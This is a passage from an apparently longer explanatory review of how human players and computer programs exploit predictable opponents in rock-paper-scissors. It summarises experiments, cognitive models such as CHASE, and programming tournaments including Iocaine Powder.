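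People are much harder to exploit than these computers. The 31 people in the 2016 experiment by Dyson and colleagues played rock 35.6% of the time, paper 32.2% and scissors 32.2%. The best response to these frequencies is to play paper every time, but this earns only 0.03 per round, or about 10 net wins in 300 rounds, compared with 150 against the computer that favoured one shape two thirds of the time. A player would need to see over 4,000 moves to show with 95% reliability that paper was a better reply than rock. Individuals can be more biased than the average, and exploiting patterns in the order of their moves may earn more, but few people will follow a rule 90% of the time for 300 rounds.

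## People against opponents whose strategy changes between blocks

Many people fail to find the best reply to an unchanging opponent, even over 300 rounds. If the opponent changes strategy partway through, players must also notice the change and give up a reply that used to work. In some experiments the computer opponent changed strategy without warning, while in others the researchers presented each new strategy as a new opponent, so players knew when to start again.

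### From random play to a strong bias

Danckert and colleagues published an early experiment with unannounced changes in 2012. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Stöttinger and colleagues (2014), in *Sequential Decisions*, describe its design and reanalyse part of its data. Each person played 600 rounds against a computer that changed strategy twice:

- For the first 200 rounds, the computer chose all three shapes with equal probability.
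- For the next 200, it played rock half the time.
- For the last 200, it played paper 80% of the time.

If the computer split its other moves evenly, the best response would have earned 0.25 net wins per round in the second block and 0.70 in the third, as in the earlier examples.

The experiment compared healthy people with patients who had damage to the left or right hemisphere of the brain. No group showed signs of learning the weaker bias. In principle, 200 rounds are enough to learn it, because a player needs about 73 moves to find the best reply to 50% rock with 95% reliability. But a player who also counted the 200 random rounds before the change would need about 170, which leaves little time to profit.

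Healthy people did learn the stronger bias. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared them with a program called ELPH, which predicts an opponent's next move from what the opponent has played after each recent pattern of moves. ELPH won more often than the healthy players in rounds 11 to 40 of the last block, but after that their win rates did not reliably differ. Someone who weighted all earlier rounds equally would have kept playing paper until about round 143 of the block, so healthy people must have discounted or ignored much of the older evidence.

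They still fell short of the best response. Healthy players typically chose scissors about as often as the computer chose paper, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who matches all three shapes earns 0.49 per round, compared with 0.70 for always choosing scissors. Anderson and Danckert report in *Updating Mental Models* that nine of the ten patients with left-hemisphere damage did better by choosing scissors almost every time.

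Most patients with right-hemisphere damage failed to exploit the bias. Anderson and Danckert classified nine of 13 as still playing more or less at random. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues counted 14 such patients and found that six played better than chance in the last 100 rounds.

A player who chooses the three shapes with equal frequency wins a third of the rounds both before and after the computer starts to favour paper. The change shows only in the computer's moves, so someone who watches just the results has no reason to try anything new.

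### Why some patients did not adjust

Stöttinger, Guay and colleagues (2018), in *Updating impairments and the failure to explore new hypotheses*, report that patients with right-hemisphere damage quickly abandoned their old way of playing after their opponent's bias changed, but did not adopt the best reply to the new bias. They also tried fewer alternatives than other people. This suggests that they noticed the change but did not work out how to respond.

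Giving up too soon may have been part of the problem. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues fitted a learning model to each patient's moves. Among patients who never exploited the bias, the latest result made up an average of 42% of their estimate of how good an idea was, compared with 12% among those who succeeded. These percentages correspond to memories of roughly two and eight rounds. Even the best reply to 80% paper loses about one round in ten, so a player who reacts strongly to each loss will keep abandoning it. However, the two groups had only eight and six patients, and the percentages are estimates from a model.

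*Statistical Learning as a Tool for Rehabilitation in Spatial Neglect* (Shaqiri, Anderson and Danckert, 2013) suggests that weaker working memory could also explain the failure. The fitted models offer little support for this, because patients with right-hemisphere damage appeared to use as many of the computer's recent moves as healthy people did. Most people in both groups used one or two.

### Why similar strategies are easier to switch between

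The 2012 experiment provides little evidence about how people give up a reply that has worked, because nobody had learned to exploit the computer before the last block. Stöttinger and colleagues ran a better test in *The Effects of Prior Learned Strategies on Updating an Opponent's Strategy* (2014). The computer first either favoured certain shapes or followed a rule based on the player's own moves, then switched strategies. People generally adjusted more efficiently when the two strategies were more alike.

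A conference poster from the same laboratory, *Is set shifting enough to explain updating?*, describes the difference as one between the content of a pattern and its type. An opponent who switches from 80% paper to 80% scissors changes only the content, which is the shape they favour. People took longer to adjust when the type changed, as when the opponent went from favouring one shape to following a rule based on the player's moves.

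The likely reason is that a player can keep using the same method when only the favourite shape changes. A player who tracks the computer's most common recent move will find the new favourite within a few rounds. But suppose the computer stops favouring paper and starts playing whatever beats the player's last move. A player who has settled on scissors will face rock every time, which looks like a new favourite. When the player changes to paper, the computer plays rock once more and then switches to scissors. The player may keep looking for a favourite shape even though the computer's move now depends on the player's own last move.

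Players can also detect a change more easily from their results when one strong bias replaces another. If the computer goes from 80% paper to 80% rock, a player who always chooses scissors goes from winning 80% of rounds to losing 80%. Filipowicz, Stöttinger and colleagues (2015) tested this change in *Updating impairments following Right Brain Damage* and found that patients with right-hemisphere damage still had more trouble than healthy people, so a lack of warning can't fully explain their difficulty. Stöttinger, Guay and colleagues had taken the view that such patients struggle mainly with gradual change, having found that they did no worse than patients with left-hemisphere damage on a card-sorting test, in which a correct answer suddenly becomes wrong. The 2015 result is hard to reconcile with that view, because a switch from paper to rock is almost as abrupt.

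### Opponents who reason zero, one or two steps

Most of these experiments involved small groups and simple biases. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, studied 553 people in nine substudies, playing against either another person or a computer. The researchers also varied whether players had three or four moves, whether they could see the last 12 rounds, and whether the game was zero-sum. People typically played six matches of 30 to 40 rounds and were paid by score.

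The computer opponents differed in how many steps of reasoning they applied to earlier moves. This number is called the level, and each computer kept one level for a block of 40 rounds:

- A level-0 player tends to repeat the moves they have made most often in recent rounds.
- A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is at level 0, predicts that they will repeat their recent moves, and plays to beat them.
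- A level-2 player assumes that the opponent is at level 1 and is therefore about to play whatever beats the level-2 player's own recent moves. The level-2 player chooses the move that beats that reply.

A player has to reason exactly one step further than one of these opponents to beat it. Suppose both sides have just played paper, and the computer considers only the last round and never moves at random. The table shows the computer's next three moves if the player wins every round.

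| Computer | Rule | Computer's next three moves | Winning replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Repeat its own last move | Paper, paper, paper | Scissors, scissors, scissors |
| Level 1 | Beat the player's last move | Scissors, paper, rock | Rock, scissors, paper |
| Level 2 | Beat the move that would beat its own last move | Rock, scissors, paper | Paper, rock, scissors |

The level-1 computer plays the move that beats the player's previous move. If the player chose paper, the computer plays scissors. If the player then chooses rock, the computer plays paper in the next round. The level-2 computer plays the move that beats a level-1 player's reply to the computer's own previous move. If the computer last played paper, a level-1 player would reply with scissors, so the computer plays rock.

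The level-1 and level-2 computers follow fixed rules, but their move frequencies are not fixed. The best response therefore depends on the rule, which a player could not find just by counting moves. The same is true of RotateBot, a program that cycles through the moves.

Counting can even make things worse. A player who always plays the move that would have beaten the computer's last one wins every round against this level-0 computer, breaks even on average against level 1, and loses every round to level 2, which is designed to beat this strategy.

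The computers in the experiment based their moves on more than one past round, so they could favour the same shape for a while before switching. Suppose a level-1 computer gives the player's latest move a weight of 0.3 and gives older moves gradually less weight. If the player has long played scissors and then starts choosing the winning reply every round, the computer plays rock, rock, scissors, scissors, paper, and then repeats rock, scissors, paper. The computer's moves change because the player's moves change, even though its rule stays the same.

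### From past moves to beliefs about the opponent

Buergi and colleagues built CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), a three-part model of how people might play against opponents whose strategy changes between blocks.

The first part predicts what a level-0 player will do. It keeps a recency-weighted estimate of how often the player has used each shape, with the same updating formula as in the earlier section on memory. Call these estimates A(rock), A(paper) and A(scissors). The probability of rock is then

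exp(β × A(rock)) / [exp(β × A(rock)) + exp(β × A(paper)) + exp(β × A(scissors))]

and the other two shapes have matching formulas. The number β controls how closely choices follow the estimates. If β is 0, all three shapes are equally likely. If β is 5 and the estimates are 0.6 for rock and 0.2 for each of the others, the player chooses rock about 79% of the time.

The second part adds steps of reasoning. A level-1 player calculates each move's expected payoff against the predicted level-0 probabilities, then chooses using the same kind of formula, with payoffs in place of estimates. Against the level-0 player who chooses rock 79% of the time, the expected payoff is about 0.68 for paper, 0 for rock and −0.68 for scissors. With β still at 5, the level-1 player therefore chooses paper about 97% of the time. A level-2 player applies the calculation twice, starting from their own recent moves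 instead of the opponent's.

The third part estimates the opponent's level with Bayes' rule, which increases the probability of explanations that predicted the latest evidence well:

new belief in a level = old belief × probability that this level gave to the opponent's move, divided by the sum of these products over all levels

Suppose again that both sides have just played paper. Level 0 predicts paper, level 1 scissors and level 2 rock, each with 80% probability, leaving 10% for each of the other two moves. If the player initially considers the three levels equally likely and the computer then plays scissors, the player's new beliefs are 10% for level 0, 80% for level 1 and 10% for level 2.

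Suppose the player won that round with rock. A level-0 computer would probably repeat scissors, while level 1 and level 2 would both favour paper. The player therefore chooses scissors. If the computer shows paper, the player's beliefs become about 1% for level 0, 88% for level 1 and 11% for level 2. Level 1 is still eight times as likely as level 2, because both predicted paper.

Before each round, the model combines the predictions of all the levels the player considers, weighted by these beliefs, and usually chooses the move with the highest expected payoff. A player whose maximum level is 3 can consider opponents at levels 0, 1 and 2.

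The model has five parameters for each person: β, the maximum level, the weight of recent moves, the weight of losses compared with wins, and γ, which sets how strongly the person reacts to evidence about the opponent's level. In the example, the first scissors would raise the belief in level 1 from one third to only about 50% if γ were 1, but to 94% if γ were 5. In the model, some people adjust faster than others because their γ is higher.

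### How well people adapted

In the two substudies that Buergi and colleagues used to compare scores, 86 people played against computers at all three levels. Their average net score per round was clearly above 0 at each level, but it fell by about 0.06 with each additional level. A decline is expected if each step of reasoning makes the reply harder to find.

More than 95% of people adapted to at least some of the opponents, and about 80% adapted to all three levels. The fitted maximum level was 3 for 79% of them. Within a block, people increasingly chose the reply that suited the computer's level.

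These figures are more encouraging than the results for rule-following computers in the previous section, where a substantial minority of people played no better than chance. But Buergi and colleagues counted people as having matched an opponent's level if their moves fitted the right level more often than chance would explain. Someone could pass this test without consistently playing the best response, and so still miss much of the available gain.

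The players also had an advantage over those in the 2012 experiment because they expected a new opponent in every match. For those who played in a brain scanner, the researchers even staged delays to suggest that the next opponent was getting ready. According to the University of Zurich's *Brain Activity Reveals How Well We Mentally Size Up Others*, most participants reacted flexibly when the opponent's behaviour changed. It would be more accurate to say that they quickly learned how to play against each new opponent, since nobody had to detect an unannounced change in the middle of a match.

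CHASE would be poor at detecting a change in the opponent's level, because it has no way to forget earlier evidence. If 40 rounds have pointed to level 0, it takes about 40 equally informative rounds of level-1 play before the two levels look equally likely. A full count of past moves has the same problem when move frequencies change. Buergi and colleagues avoided it by resetting the model's beliefs at the start of each block, and they suggest evolving opponents as a topic for future work.

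### Predicting the opponent or repeating what wins

Buergi and colleagues compared CHASE with several other models. One repeats moves that have earned points, and another is fictitious play, which is limited to level 1. Others combine these two or use a less formal way to track the opponent's level. CHASE explained people's moves best in all nine substudies, even after a penalty for its larger number of parameters. With the data pooled, the probability that CHASE described more players than any other model was practically 1.

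A separate comparison tested whether people assume that a level-0 opponent repeats frequent moves or moves that have won points. The results favored the assumption about frequent moves. The probability that it was the most common assumption was above 0.99 in every substudy with computer opponents, but between 0.49 and 0.81 in the individual substudies with human opponents.

The evidence that people pay attention to frequencies is strongest in the matches against computer opponents, but those matches are the least informative. The computer opponents were themselves simplified versions of CHASE, so their moves really did depend on recency-weighted frequencies. People were right to pay attention to frequencies against them, and may have learned to do so during the match. The matches between people are a fairer test of what players assume beforehand, and in those matches the researchers also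 found some learning from rewards.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about how people choose their moves. They compared ELPH, which predicts the opponent's next move, with RELPH, a version that records which replies have won after each recent pattern. RELPH matched the healthy players' progress much better when the opponent played paper 80% of the time. ELPH learned too fast, even when the researchers limited its memory and made its choices less consistent.

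The two studies contradict each other less directly than it seems. Against a computer that plays paper 80% of the time, predicting its move and repeating what wins both lead to scissors, so the methods differ mainly in how fast they get there. The healthy group also had only 12 people. Against a level-2 computer, the winning move keeps changing, so a player who just repeats successful moves will do badly. Buergi and colleagues therefore had good reason to reject the rival reward-based model, which keeps a single value for each shape.

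RELPH is a more serious rival because it can learn a different reply to each of the computer's last moves. To beat a level-2 computer that considers only the last round, a player needs just three such replies: rock after rock, paper after paper and scissors after scissors. A player could learn these by trial and error without predicting anything. Buergi and colleagues do not describe a rival of this kind.

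### Does the model describe what people think?

A model can predict people's moves without describing how they chose them. If memory is limited to one round, the level-1 and level-2 rules are two of the four simple rules that Brockbank and Vul used. People learned those rules and didn't need to imagine how the computer reasoned, because they could notice a regularity such as "the computer beats my last move."

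The two levels are also hard to tell apart. If the player wins every round, level-1 and level-2 computers go through the same cycle of rock, scissors, paper. A player who has noticed this cycle can therefore beat either computer without forming any belief about its level. Random moves and longer memories complicate this, but the levels remain hard to distinguish.

Response times give the model some support. People took longer over moves that the model assigned to higher levels, as expected if each step of reasoning takes time. But the effect was small, and harder choices could take longer for other reasons.

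Buergi and colleagues also used the brain scans to predict the model's estimate of how much each person's belief about the opponent's level changed from round to round. The average correlation between the predictions and the model's estimates was 0.82 for people whose scans were not used to build the predictor, and 0.67 in a separate sample of 47 people. The result held after the researchers allowed for surprise, rewards, response times and steady trends over the match.

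This shows that the model captures something about when people revise their view of an opponent, but less about what they are revising. Someone learning the order of the computer's moves would also change their mind mostly at the beginning of a match and after unexpected moves. When the researchers tried to predict the level itself from the scans, they were right only 39% of the time while people were choosing and 43% of the time after people saw the result, compared with 33% for guessing among the three levels.

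People may make some choices without considering the opponent. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* considers players who sometimes ignore past rounds and choose at random. This can free them from a poor strategy and makes them harder to predict, but it also prevents them from noticing the opponent's habits. CHASE treats random choices as noise of a constant strength for each person, so it would miss a player who deliberately switched between choosing at random and using past rounds. Researchers can also have a computer search for a better model of human play, as discussed in the section on language models.

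Choices after ties and losses would be a better test of what people think, because the explanations then predict different moves. Suppose a level-1 computer that considers only the last round has been following its usual cycle, and then a random move leads to a tie in which both sides play paper. A player who has learned the cycle will expect rock next and play paper, but a player who expects the computer to beat their last move will expect scissors and play rock.

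## Play against people and other adaptive opponents

An opponent who learns can drop a habit once it starts losing them rounds, and can study the player's habits in the meantime. Exploitation should therefore gain less against people than against a computer that keeps one strategy for a whole block.

### How much people win from one another

In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul (2020) paired students for 300-round matches with the 3/0/−1 scoring. The results cover 116 people in 58 pairs. Everyone knew they were playing another person and kept the same opponent throughout.

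On average, the winner of a match finished 19.3 wins ahead of the loser. Luck alone would produce an average gap of 11.3, because two players who choose at random rarely finish level. The difference remained significant when the researchers left out the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps, so a few lopsided matches don't explain it.

The better player's true advantage is hard to estimate from these figures because luck sometimes adds to it and sometimes hides it. If luck and skill follow normal distributions, an average advantage of about 16 net wins would produce the observed gap. That is about 0.05 net wins per round, a fifth of what the best response gains against a computer that plays 50/25/25.

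Some of this advantage may not come from learning. A player who favors paper will beat one who favors rock, even if neither pays attention to the other. Brockbank and Vul regard the wide gaps as strong evidence of exploitation, but a lucky match-up could produce the same final scores.

They also looked for winning streaks, which would suggest that players found a pattern, used it for a while and lost it when the opponent changed. With few exceptions, winning one round made a player hardly more likely to win the next. The test was reasonably sensitive, since in a single match it would detect one streak of 15 extra wins and another of 15 extra losses more than half the time. The better players therefore seem to have had a small, steady advantage, which fits either explanation.

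### What they could have won

People's moves contained far more regularity than their opponents used. For each player, Brockbank and Vul calculated how much an opponent could have won by knowing a particular kind of pattern. An opponent who knew only how often the player chose each shape would have won by more than the actual average gap of 19.3. The most useful pattern was how the player's next change of move depended on both the last result and the previous change. An opponent who knew it would have had about 90 net wins in 300 rounds.

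These estimates are too high because they use the same 300 moves both to find the pattern and to measure what it would earn. Even a random player's record contains accidental patterns. The best reply to a random player's overall frequencies, chosen in hindsight, appears to earn about 15 net wins. Dividing the record into three situations, such as a win, a tie and a loss, raises this to about 25, and dividing it into nine, as the most profitable pattern requires, raises it to about 44. Chance could therefore account for much of the 90.

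### Which patterns opponents profited from

A second analysis of the same matches, by Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, asks which patterns explain who won. It measures predictability with entropy, calculated for move frequencies r, p and s as

−(r log₂ r + p log₂ p + s log₂ s)

Lower entropy means more predictable play. Playing all three shapes equally often gives the highest possible entropy, 1.585 bits. A 50/25/25 split gives 1.5 bits, an 80/10/10 split gives 0.92, and always playing the same shape gives 0.

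Entropy doesn't show how much an opponent can win. Someone who plays 60% rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors has the same entropy as someone who plays 60% rock, 10% paper and 30% scissors, but always playing paper averages 0.50 net wins per round against the first and 0.30 against the second. Brockbank and Vul therefore also calculate the expected net wins from each pattern.

Simple patterns can look like complex ones. Someone who plays too much rock will also play too much rock after paper, after a win and after two scissors in a row. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the part of each complex pattern that simpler ones could explain. People's moves still showed some complex patterns, although accidental patterns again inflate the figures.

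Two simple patterns predicted the gap between winner and loser:

- how often players repeated their last move, changed to the shape that beats it, or changed to the shape that loses to it;
- how players' moves depended on the opponent's previous move.

Once the analysis accounted for simpler patterns, more complex ones did not significantly help to explain the gaps between players. This suggests that people mainly exploit their opponents' simple habits, as they do against computers with fixed rules. But the evidence is modest. With only 58 matches and several patterns tested, one of the two results could easily be due to chance. Gaps would also be larger between more predictable players if one player's habits just happened to beat the other's, without either player exploiting them.

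### When players can see the opponent's record

The students had to remember their opponent's moves, but Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, studied a game in which players could look them up. Roshambull was a Facebook application sponsored by Red Bull, and about 340,000 people started at least one match in its first three months in 2007. The first player to win two rounds won the match. Before each match, both players saw how often their opponent had chosen each shape in the past and every move from the opponent's last five matches.

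The analysis covers the first round of each match. Players used the records. They played paper 27% of the time when the opponent had opened with rock less than 25% of the time, and 47% of the time when the opponent had opened with rock more than 42% of the time. Among the 7,758 players who had played at least 100 matches, 47% responded to the records to a statistically significant degree.

They also sensibly trusted long records more than short ones. When the expected payoff from the best reply to an opponent's record was one standard deviation higher than usual, inexperienced players were about 14 percentage points more likely to choose that reply if the opponent had played more than 46 matches, but less than 2 points more likely if the opponent had played fewer than 14.

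Batzilis and colleagues estimated how often experienced players used three approaches. They ignored the record in 74% of first rounds and played the best reply to it in 18.5%. In the remaining 7.7%, they went one step further and beat the move that would be the opponent's best reply to their own record. (A simpler rule, beating the opponent's most common move, described most players better than the true best reply.)

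The table shows what players won in the first round, and what they would have won by always using one approach.

| Player or approach | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Net wins per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 33.8 | 33.8 | 0 |
| Experienced players | 34.7 | 33.2 | 1.5 |
| Always the best reply to the opponent's record | 35.1 | 32.6 | 2.5 |
| Always one step further | 42.7 | 27.7 | 14.9 |
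| Best response to the opponent's predicted move | 41.7 | 27.4 | 14.3 |

The predictions in the last row come from a statistical model of how players respond to records. Batzilis and colleagues fitted the model to half the data and tested it on the other half, so accidental patterns don't inflate this result the way they inflate the one for the student pairs.

Experienced players gained only about a tenth of what a full best response would have earned. Even this may overstate the benefit of experience, because winners may be more likely to keep playing. The experienced players' gains came from less experienced players.

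Knowing how the opponent used the player's record helped much more than knowing the opponent's record, because most people opened with each shape about equally often. Suppose an opponent makes the best reply to the player's record 14% of the time and otherwise plays at random. A player who always beats that reply wins those 14% of rounds and breaks even on average in the rest, for a net score of 0.14 per round.

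Players who tried to exploit a small bias created a larger one in their own play. Few people exploited this larger bias, probably because Roshambull never showed players their own record, and someone with dozens of past matches would have had to remember or write down how they had opened each one. The advantage would shrink if many people began to exploit it, because their opponents could then learn to expect it.

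### Computers that learn the player's habits

Matches between people don't show what each player was trying to exploit. To control this, Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, had students play against bots. They analysed data from 192 students, who each played 300 rounds against one of eight bots. Each bot counted the player's past moves in a different way, predicted the most likely next move and played the move that beats it. The students knew nothing about their bot's strategy.

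The bots differed in how many separate counts they kept.

| Counts | What the bots tracked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | How the player's moves related to the player's own last move, or to the bot's last move | People beat both bots |
| 9 | What the player did after each possible move of their own, each possible move of the bot, or each result | People beat the bot that tracked responses to its own moves and were about level with the other two |
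| 27 | What the player did after each pair of earlier moves, or after each combination of the last result and the player's previous change of move | All three bots beat people |

People could beat the simplest bots on average because those bots were also predictable. Suppose a player has most often changed to the shape that beats their last move, and has just played rock. The bot that compares each of the player's moves with the player's previous one predicts paper and plays scissors, so the player wins by repeating rock. This works until repeats become the most common choice. The bot then predicts another rock and plays paper, and the player has to switch to scissors. A player who followed this routine perfectly would average about two thirds of a net win per round.

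People fell far short of that. Over 300 rounds, the eight bots' average results ranged from a net loss of about 50 to a net gain of about 50, or roughly 0.17 per round either way. Still, 39 of the 47 people who faced the two simplest bots finished ahead, which would be very unlikely if they had learned nothing about the bot.

Against the two most successful bots, only 8 of 46 people broke even or better. The rest would probably have done better with equilibrium play. Their losses are the best evidence that people's complex habits are real and that opponents can exploit them, because the bots had to find the patterns during the match rather than in hindsight.

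Brockbank and Vul found that the bots that won most were those tracking the patterns that had looked most exploitable in the earlier student pairs. The correlation was 0.96, but it is based on only eight bots. The method used for the pairs also makes complex patterns look more exploitable than they are, so complexity could explain much of the correlation.

They suggest that people fail to escape the complex bots because tracking so many cases takes too much memory, or because using the information is too difficult. They propose showing people the bot's strategy throughout the match to separate these explanations. A lack of effort is less likely, since people reported similar motivation whichever bot they faced. People may also struggle because a bot with 27 counts is harder to predict. Someone losing to it needs to play less regularly, but may not know which pattern in their play is causing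 the losses.

### A computer that inverted the player's moves

Some adaptive opponents are too weak to punish predictable play. In *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents*, Dyson (2021) tested 36 people in three blocks of 90 rounds. Every six rounds, the computer took the player's last six moves, replaced each with the shape that beats it, and played the results in random order. If a player had chosen four rocks, one paper and one scissors, the computer's next six moves were four papers, one scissors and one rock.

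People lost 33.4% of rounds against this computer. Another group had lost 33.9% against one that played each shape equally often, so the attempt at exploitation had no visible effect.

The computer's method explains this better than any skill of the players. Against someone with steady move frequencies, it earns the same on average as a method that remembers only one move, so even a player who chose one move 50% of the time and the other two 25% each would lose only 0.06 per round. The players in the experiment chose rock 34% of the time, paper 34% and scissors 32%, which leaves almost nothing to exploit.

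The players had habits in the order of their moves, which the computer did not use. In rounds after a loss, they changed their move 80% of the time, compared with 67% for random play. An opponent who knew this could have earned about 0.18 per round in those rounds by playing the shape that loses to the player's previous move.

A player who knew the computer's rule could have beaten it. If the player throws six rocks in a row, the computer then plays six papers, which lose to six scissors. The computer then plays six rocks, which lose to six papers, and so on, so the player wins every round after the first six. Dyson acknowledges that an opponent that uses a fixed rule to exploit people can become exploitable, and recommends stronger opponents for future experiments.

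### Whether exploitation makes people less predictable

A player who exploits a bias may cause it to disappear. Suppose one player favours rock and the other begins to play more paper. The first player now loses more often with rock and has a reason to try something else, perhaps scissors to beat the paper. As the first player's moves become more evenly spread, there is less to exploit.

Kim and colleagues looked for this process in 108 matches between nine people, with each pair playing three 300-round matches. Using the rule described earlier, they counted how often each player chose the shape that beats the opponent's most common move over the last one to ten rounds.

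People responded only weakly to recent biases. They chose the countering shape in 33.6% to 34.2% of rounds, depending on the window, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had ignored the opponent's recent moves. The highest figure amounts to fewer than three extra rounds in a 300-round match.

The average was slightly higher for windows of three to five moves, but the best-fitting length varied between people, and for the same person between matches. Kim and colleagues interpret this variation as flexible use of memory. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because it alone shifts the figure for a single match by about 2.7 percentage points, far more than the average differences between windows.

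When a player chose the shape that countered an opponent's bias, the opponent's entropy, a measure of how varied their play was, was slightly higher over the next three rounds than it would otherwise have been. The difference was about 0.05 bits when entropy was measured over five moves and 0.02 bits over ten. The calculation allowed for the opponent's current entropy, since someone who has just played five rocks in a row is likely to vary their play more anyway.

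This could happen without one player influencing the other, so Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis after shifting one player's moves to a different point in the match. The shift mostly preserved the order of each player's moves but broke the connection between moves made at the same time. Over the whole data set, the effect was not clearly stronger in the real matches than in the shifted ones.

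The real and shifted matches differed only when the opponent's last ten moves were clearly biased, which is when countering them should matter most. In those rounds, the effect was 0.014 bits in the real matches and 0.002 bits in the shifted ones. Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The difference was not reliable for individual players, who each had few such rounds.

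Even this result can't establish that being countered makes people less predictable. Nobody controlled when a player countered a bias, and attention, tiredness, a losing streak or a change of plan could affect both players' moves. With only nine participants, a few unusual people could also have skewed the result. If the effect is real, it is small and doesn't make people unpredictable in general. Only 6 of the 216 move sequences had fewer repeated patterns than the least repetitive sequence people produced against a computer that chose at random.

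Kim and colleagues propose two experiments that could settle the question. In one, a computer would favour a different shape in each block, so the researchers would control when the bias changed. In the other, they would tell some people to counter their opponent's recent bias, tell others to play as randomly as possible, and give a third group no special instructions. If the first group's opponents came to vary their choices more than the other groups' opponents did, countering would be the likely cause.

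## Tournaments between programs

A program can keep far more statistics on its opponent's habits than a person can, so matches between programs are a good test of how much a player gains by exploiting those habits when memory is not a limit.

### Where random play finishes

In a round-robin tournament, every program plays a match against every other. All the scores add up to 0, so the average score is 0, which is also the expected score of equilibrium play no matter who enters.

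The random player's rank is harder to predict than its score. Suppose ten programs play matches of 1,000 rounds. One always plays rock, one plays at random, and the other eight soon learn to beat a constant move but break even with one another. Each of the eight gets nearly 1,000 net wins from the rock player, or an average of about 111 per match over its nine matches. The random player breaks even with everyone and finishes ninth.

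Real tournament fields are similar but less extreme. When Lanctot and colleagues replayed their 43 tournament programs against one another, RandBot, which plays randomly, averaged 0.2 net wins per match and came 27th. Only 16 programs lost on average, and the bottom five accounted for about 71% of all the losses. All five were among the weak programs that the organisers had planted.

RPSContest, a later online contest, scored programs by matches won instead of net wins. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a random program wins about half its matches and ranks near the middle, while the best programs win 80% to 90%.

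### The first international competition

Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised the First International RoShamBo Programming Competition in September 1999. RoShamBo is another name for rock-paper-scissors. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. A program had access to every earlier move of the current match, but not to its opponent's identity or any information from other matches.

The submitted programs played one another and a standard set of exploitable programs that Billings (2000) calls "dummy bots". Entrants knew in advance that some opponents would be weak. Billings therefore warned them that "drawing every match isn't going to cut it" and advised them to write a "maximal" program, which takes risks to exploit weaknesses.

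Even the random player was safe only if nobody could predict its moves. Before the event, Tim Dierks submitted a program called Nostradamus, which worked out how the tournament software generated its random numbers and won every round against the random player. Billings praised it but kept it out of the official contest.

The competition had two formats. In one, the size of each win counted, which rewarded programs that beat weak opponents by the widest margins. In the other, the lowest finishers were eliminated until only strong programs were left, and a narrow win was enough.

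Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won both. Boing Boing (2002) quotes a report that it finished first in all 25 runs of the open tournament and in all six sets of 25 runs between the best programs. *Roshambo*, a page from the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), lists Phasenbot second and MegaHAL third. MegaHAL's author, Jason Hutchens, said before the event that it used the same algorithm as a data compression program. Such an algorithm suits the game because compressing data well depends on predicting what comes next.

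### How Iocaine Powder chooses a move

The name refers to a poison in *The Princess Bride*, a story in which one character tries to work out which cup is poisoned by reasoning about what the other expects. The program makes each move as follows:

1. Several predictors guess the opponent's next move. One counts past moves. Others use history matching, which searches the record for an earlier point where the latest few moves also occurred, and predicts whatever came next.
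2. The program turns each predictor into six strategies, which differ in how far they assume the opponent has thought ahead.
3. After every round, it works out what each strategy would have earned.
4. It plays the move recommended by the strategy with the best record.

Three of the six strategies start from a prediction of the opponent's move. The other three apply the same predictor to the program's own moves, in case the opponent is also predicting them. The table shows what each strategy plays when the predicted move is rock.

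| Predicted move | What the program assumes | Program's move |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's rock | The opponent plays rock | Paper |
| Opponent's rock | The opponent expects paper and plays scissors | Rock |
| Opponent's rock | The opponent expects rock and plays paper | Scissors |
| Program's own rock | The opponent expects rock and plays paper | Scissors |
| Program's own rock | The opponent expects scissors and plays rock | Paper |
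| Program's own rock | The opponent expects paper and plays scissors | Rock |

With three moves, a further step of reasoning leads back to the start, so the list is complete. Each move appears in it twice, so a prediction alone does not determine which move to play. The choice depends entirely on which strategy has worked.

FreqBot2, one of the planted programs, plays whatever beats its opponent's most frequent move. If Iocaine Powder has mostly played rock, FreqBot2 plays paper, and the strategy in the fourth row wins with scissors. The second row deals with the trap described earlier, in which an opponent lures the player into playing paper.

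To escape such a trap quickly, the program can't give old successes too much weight. It therefore scores its strategies over several periods, from the whole match down to the last round, and chooses among these periods by how well each has worked so far. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* calls this extra layer a "meta-meta-strategy", and it lets the program adjust its memory window if the opponent changes.

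Random guessing is one of Iocaine Powder's options, so the program falls back on equilibrium play when no other option has done better. This worked well in matches run by Lanctot and colleagues, where no program beat it by more than about 5 net wins per 1,000 rounds on average. But the fallback does not guarantee that it will avoid losing, because its source code is public and an opponent could run a copy to predict every choice that doesn't involve chance.

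### Two measures of success

Lanctot and colleagues turned the old programs into a benchmark, a standard test for new methods. Their 43 bots comprise 25 entrants and 18 planted programs. The benchmark has two main measures, both in net wins per 1,000-round match:

- the average return, which is a program's average result against a bot drawn at random from the 43;
- the worst loss, which is how much it loses on average to whichever of the 43 does best against it.

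A program's worst loss usually underestimates its exploitability, because the field may not include its most dangerous opponent. To check this, the researchers trained eight learning agents against each bot separately. The best of the eight won an average of 420 per match, compared with 316 for the best of the 43 bots.

Subtracting the worst loss from the average return gives a combined score, which can change the ranking a great deal.

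| Program | Average return | Worst loss | Combined score | Rank by return | Rank by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 | 1 | 1 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 | 250 | 2 | 2 |
| RussRocker4 | 172 | 530 | −357 | 8 | 29 |
| RandBot | 0 | 1 | −1 | 27 | 17 |
| RockBot | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 | 42 | 42 |

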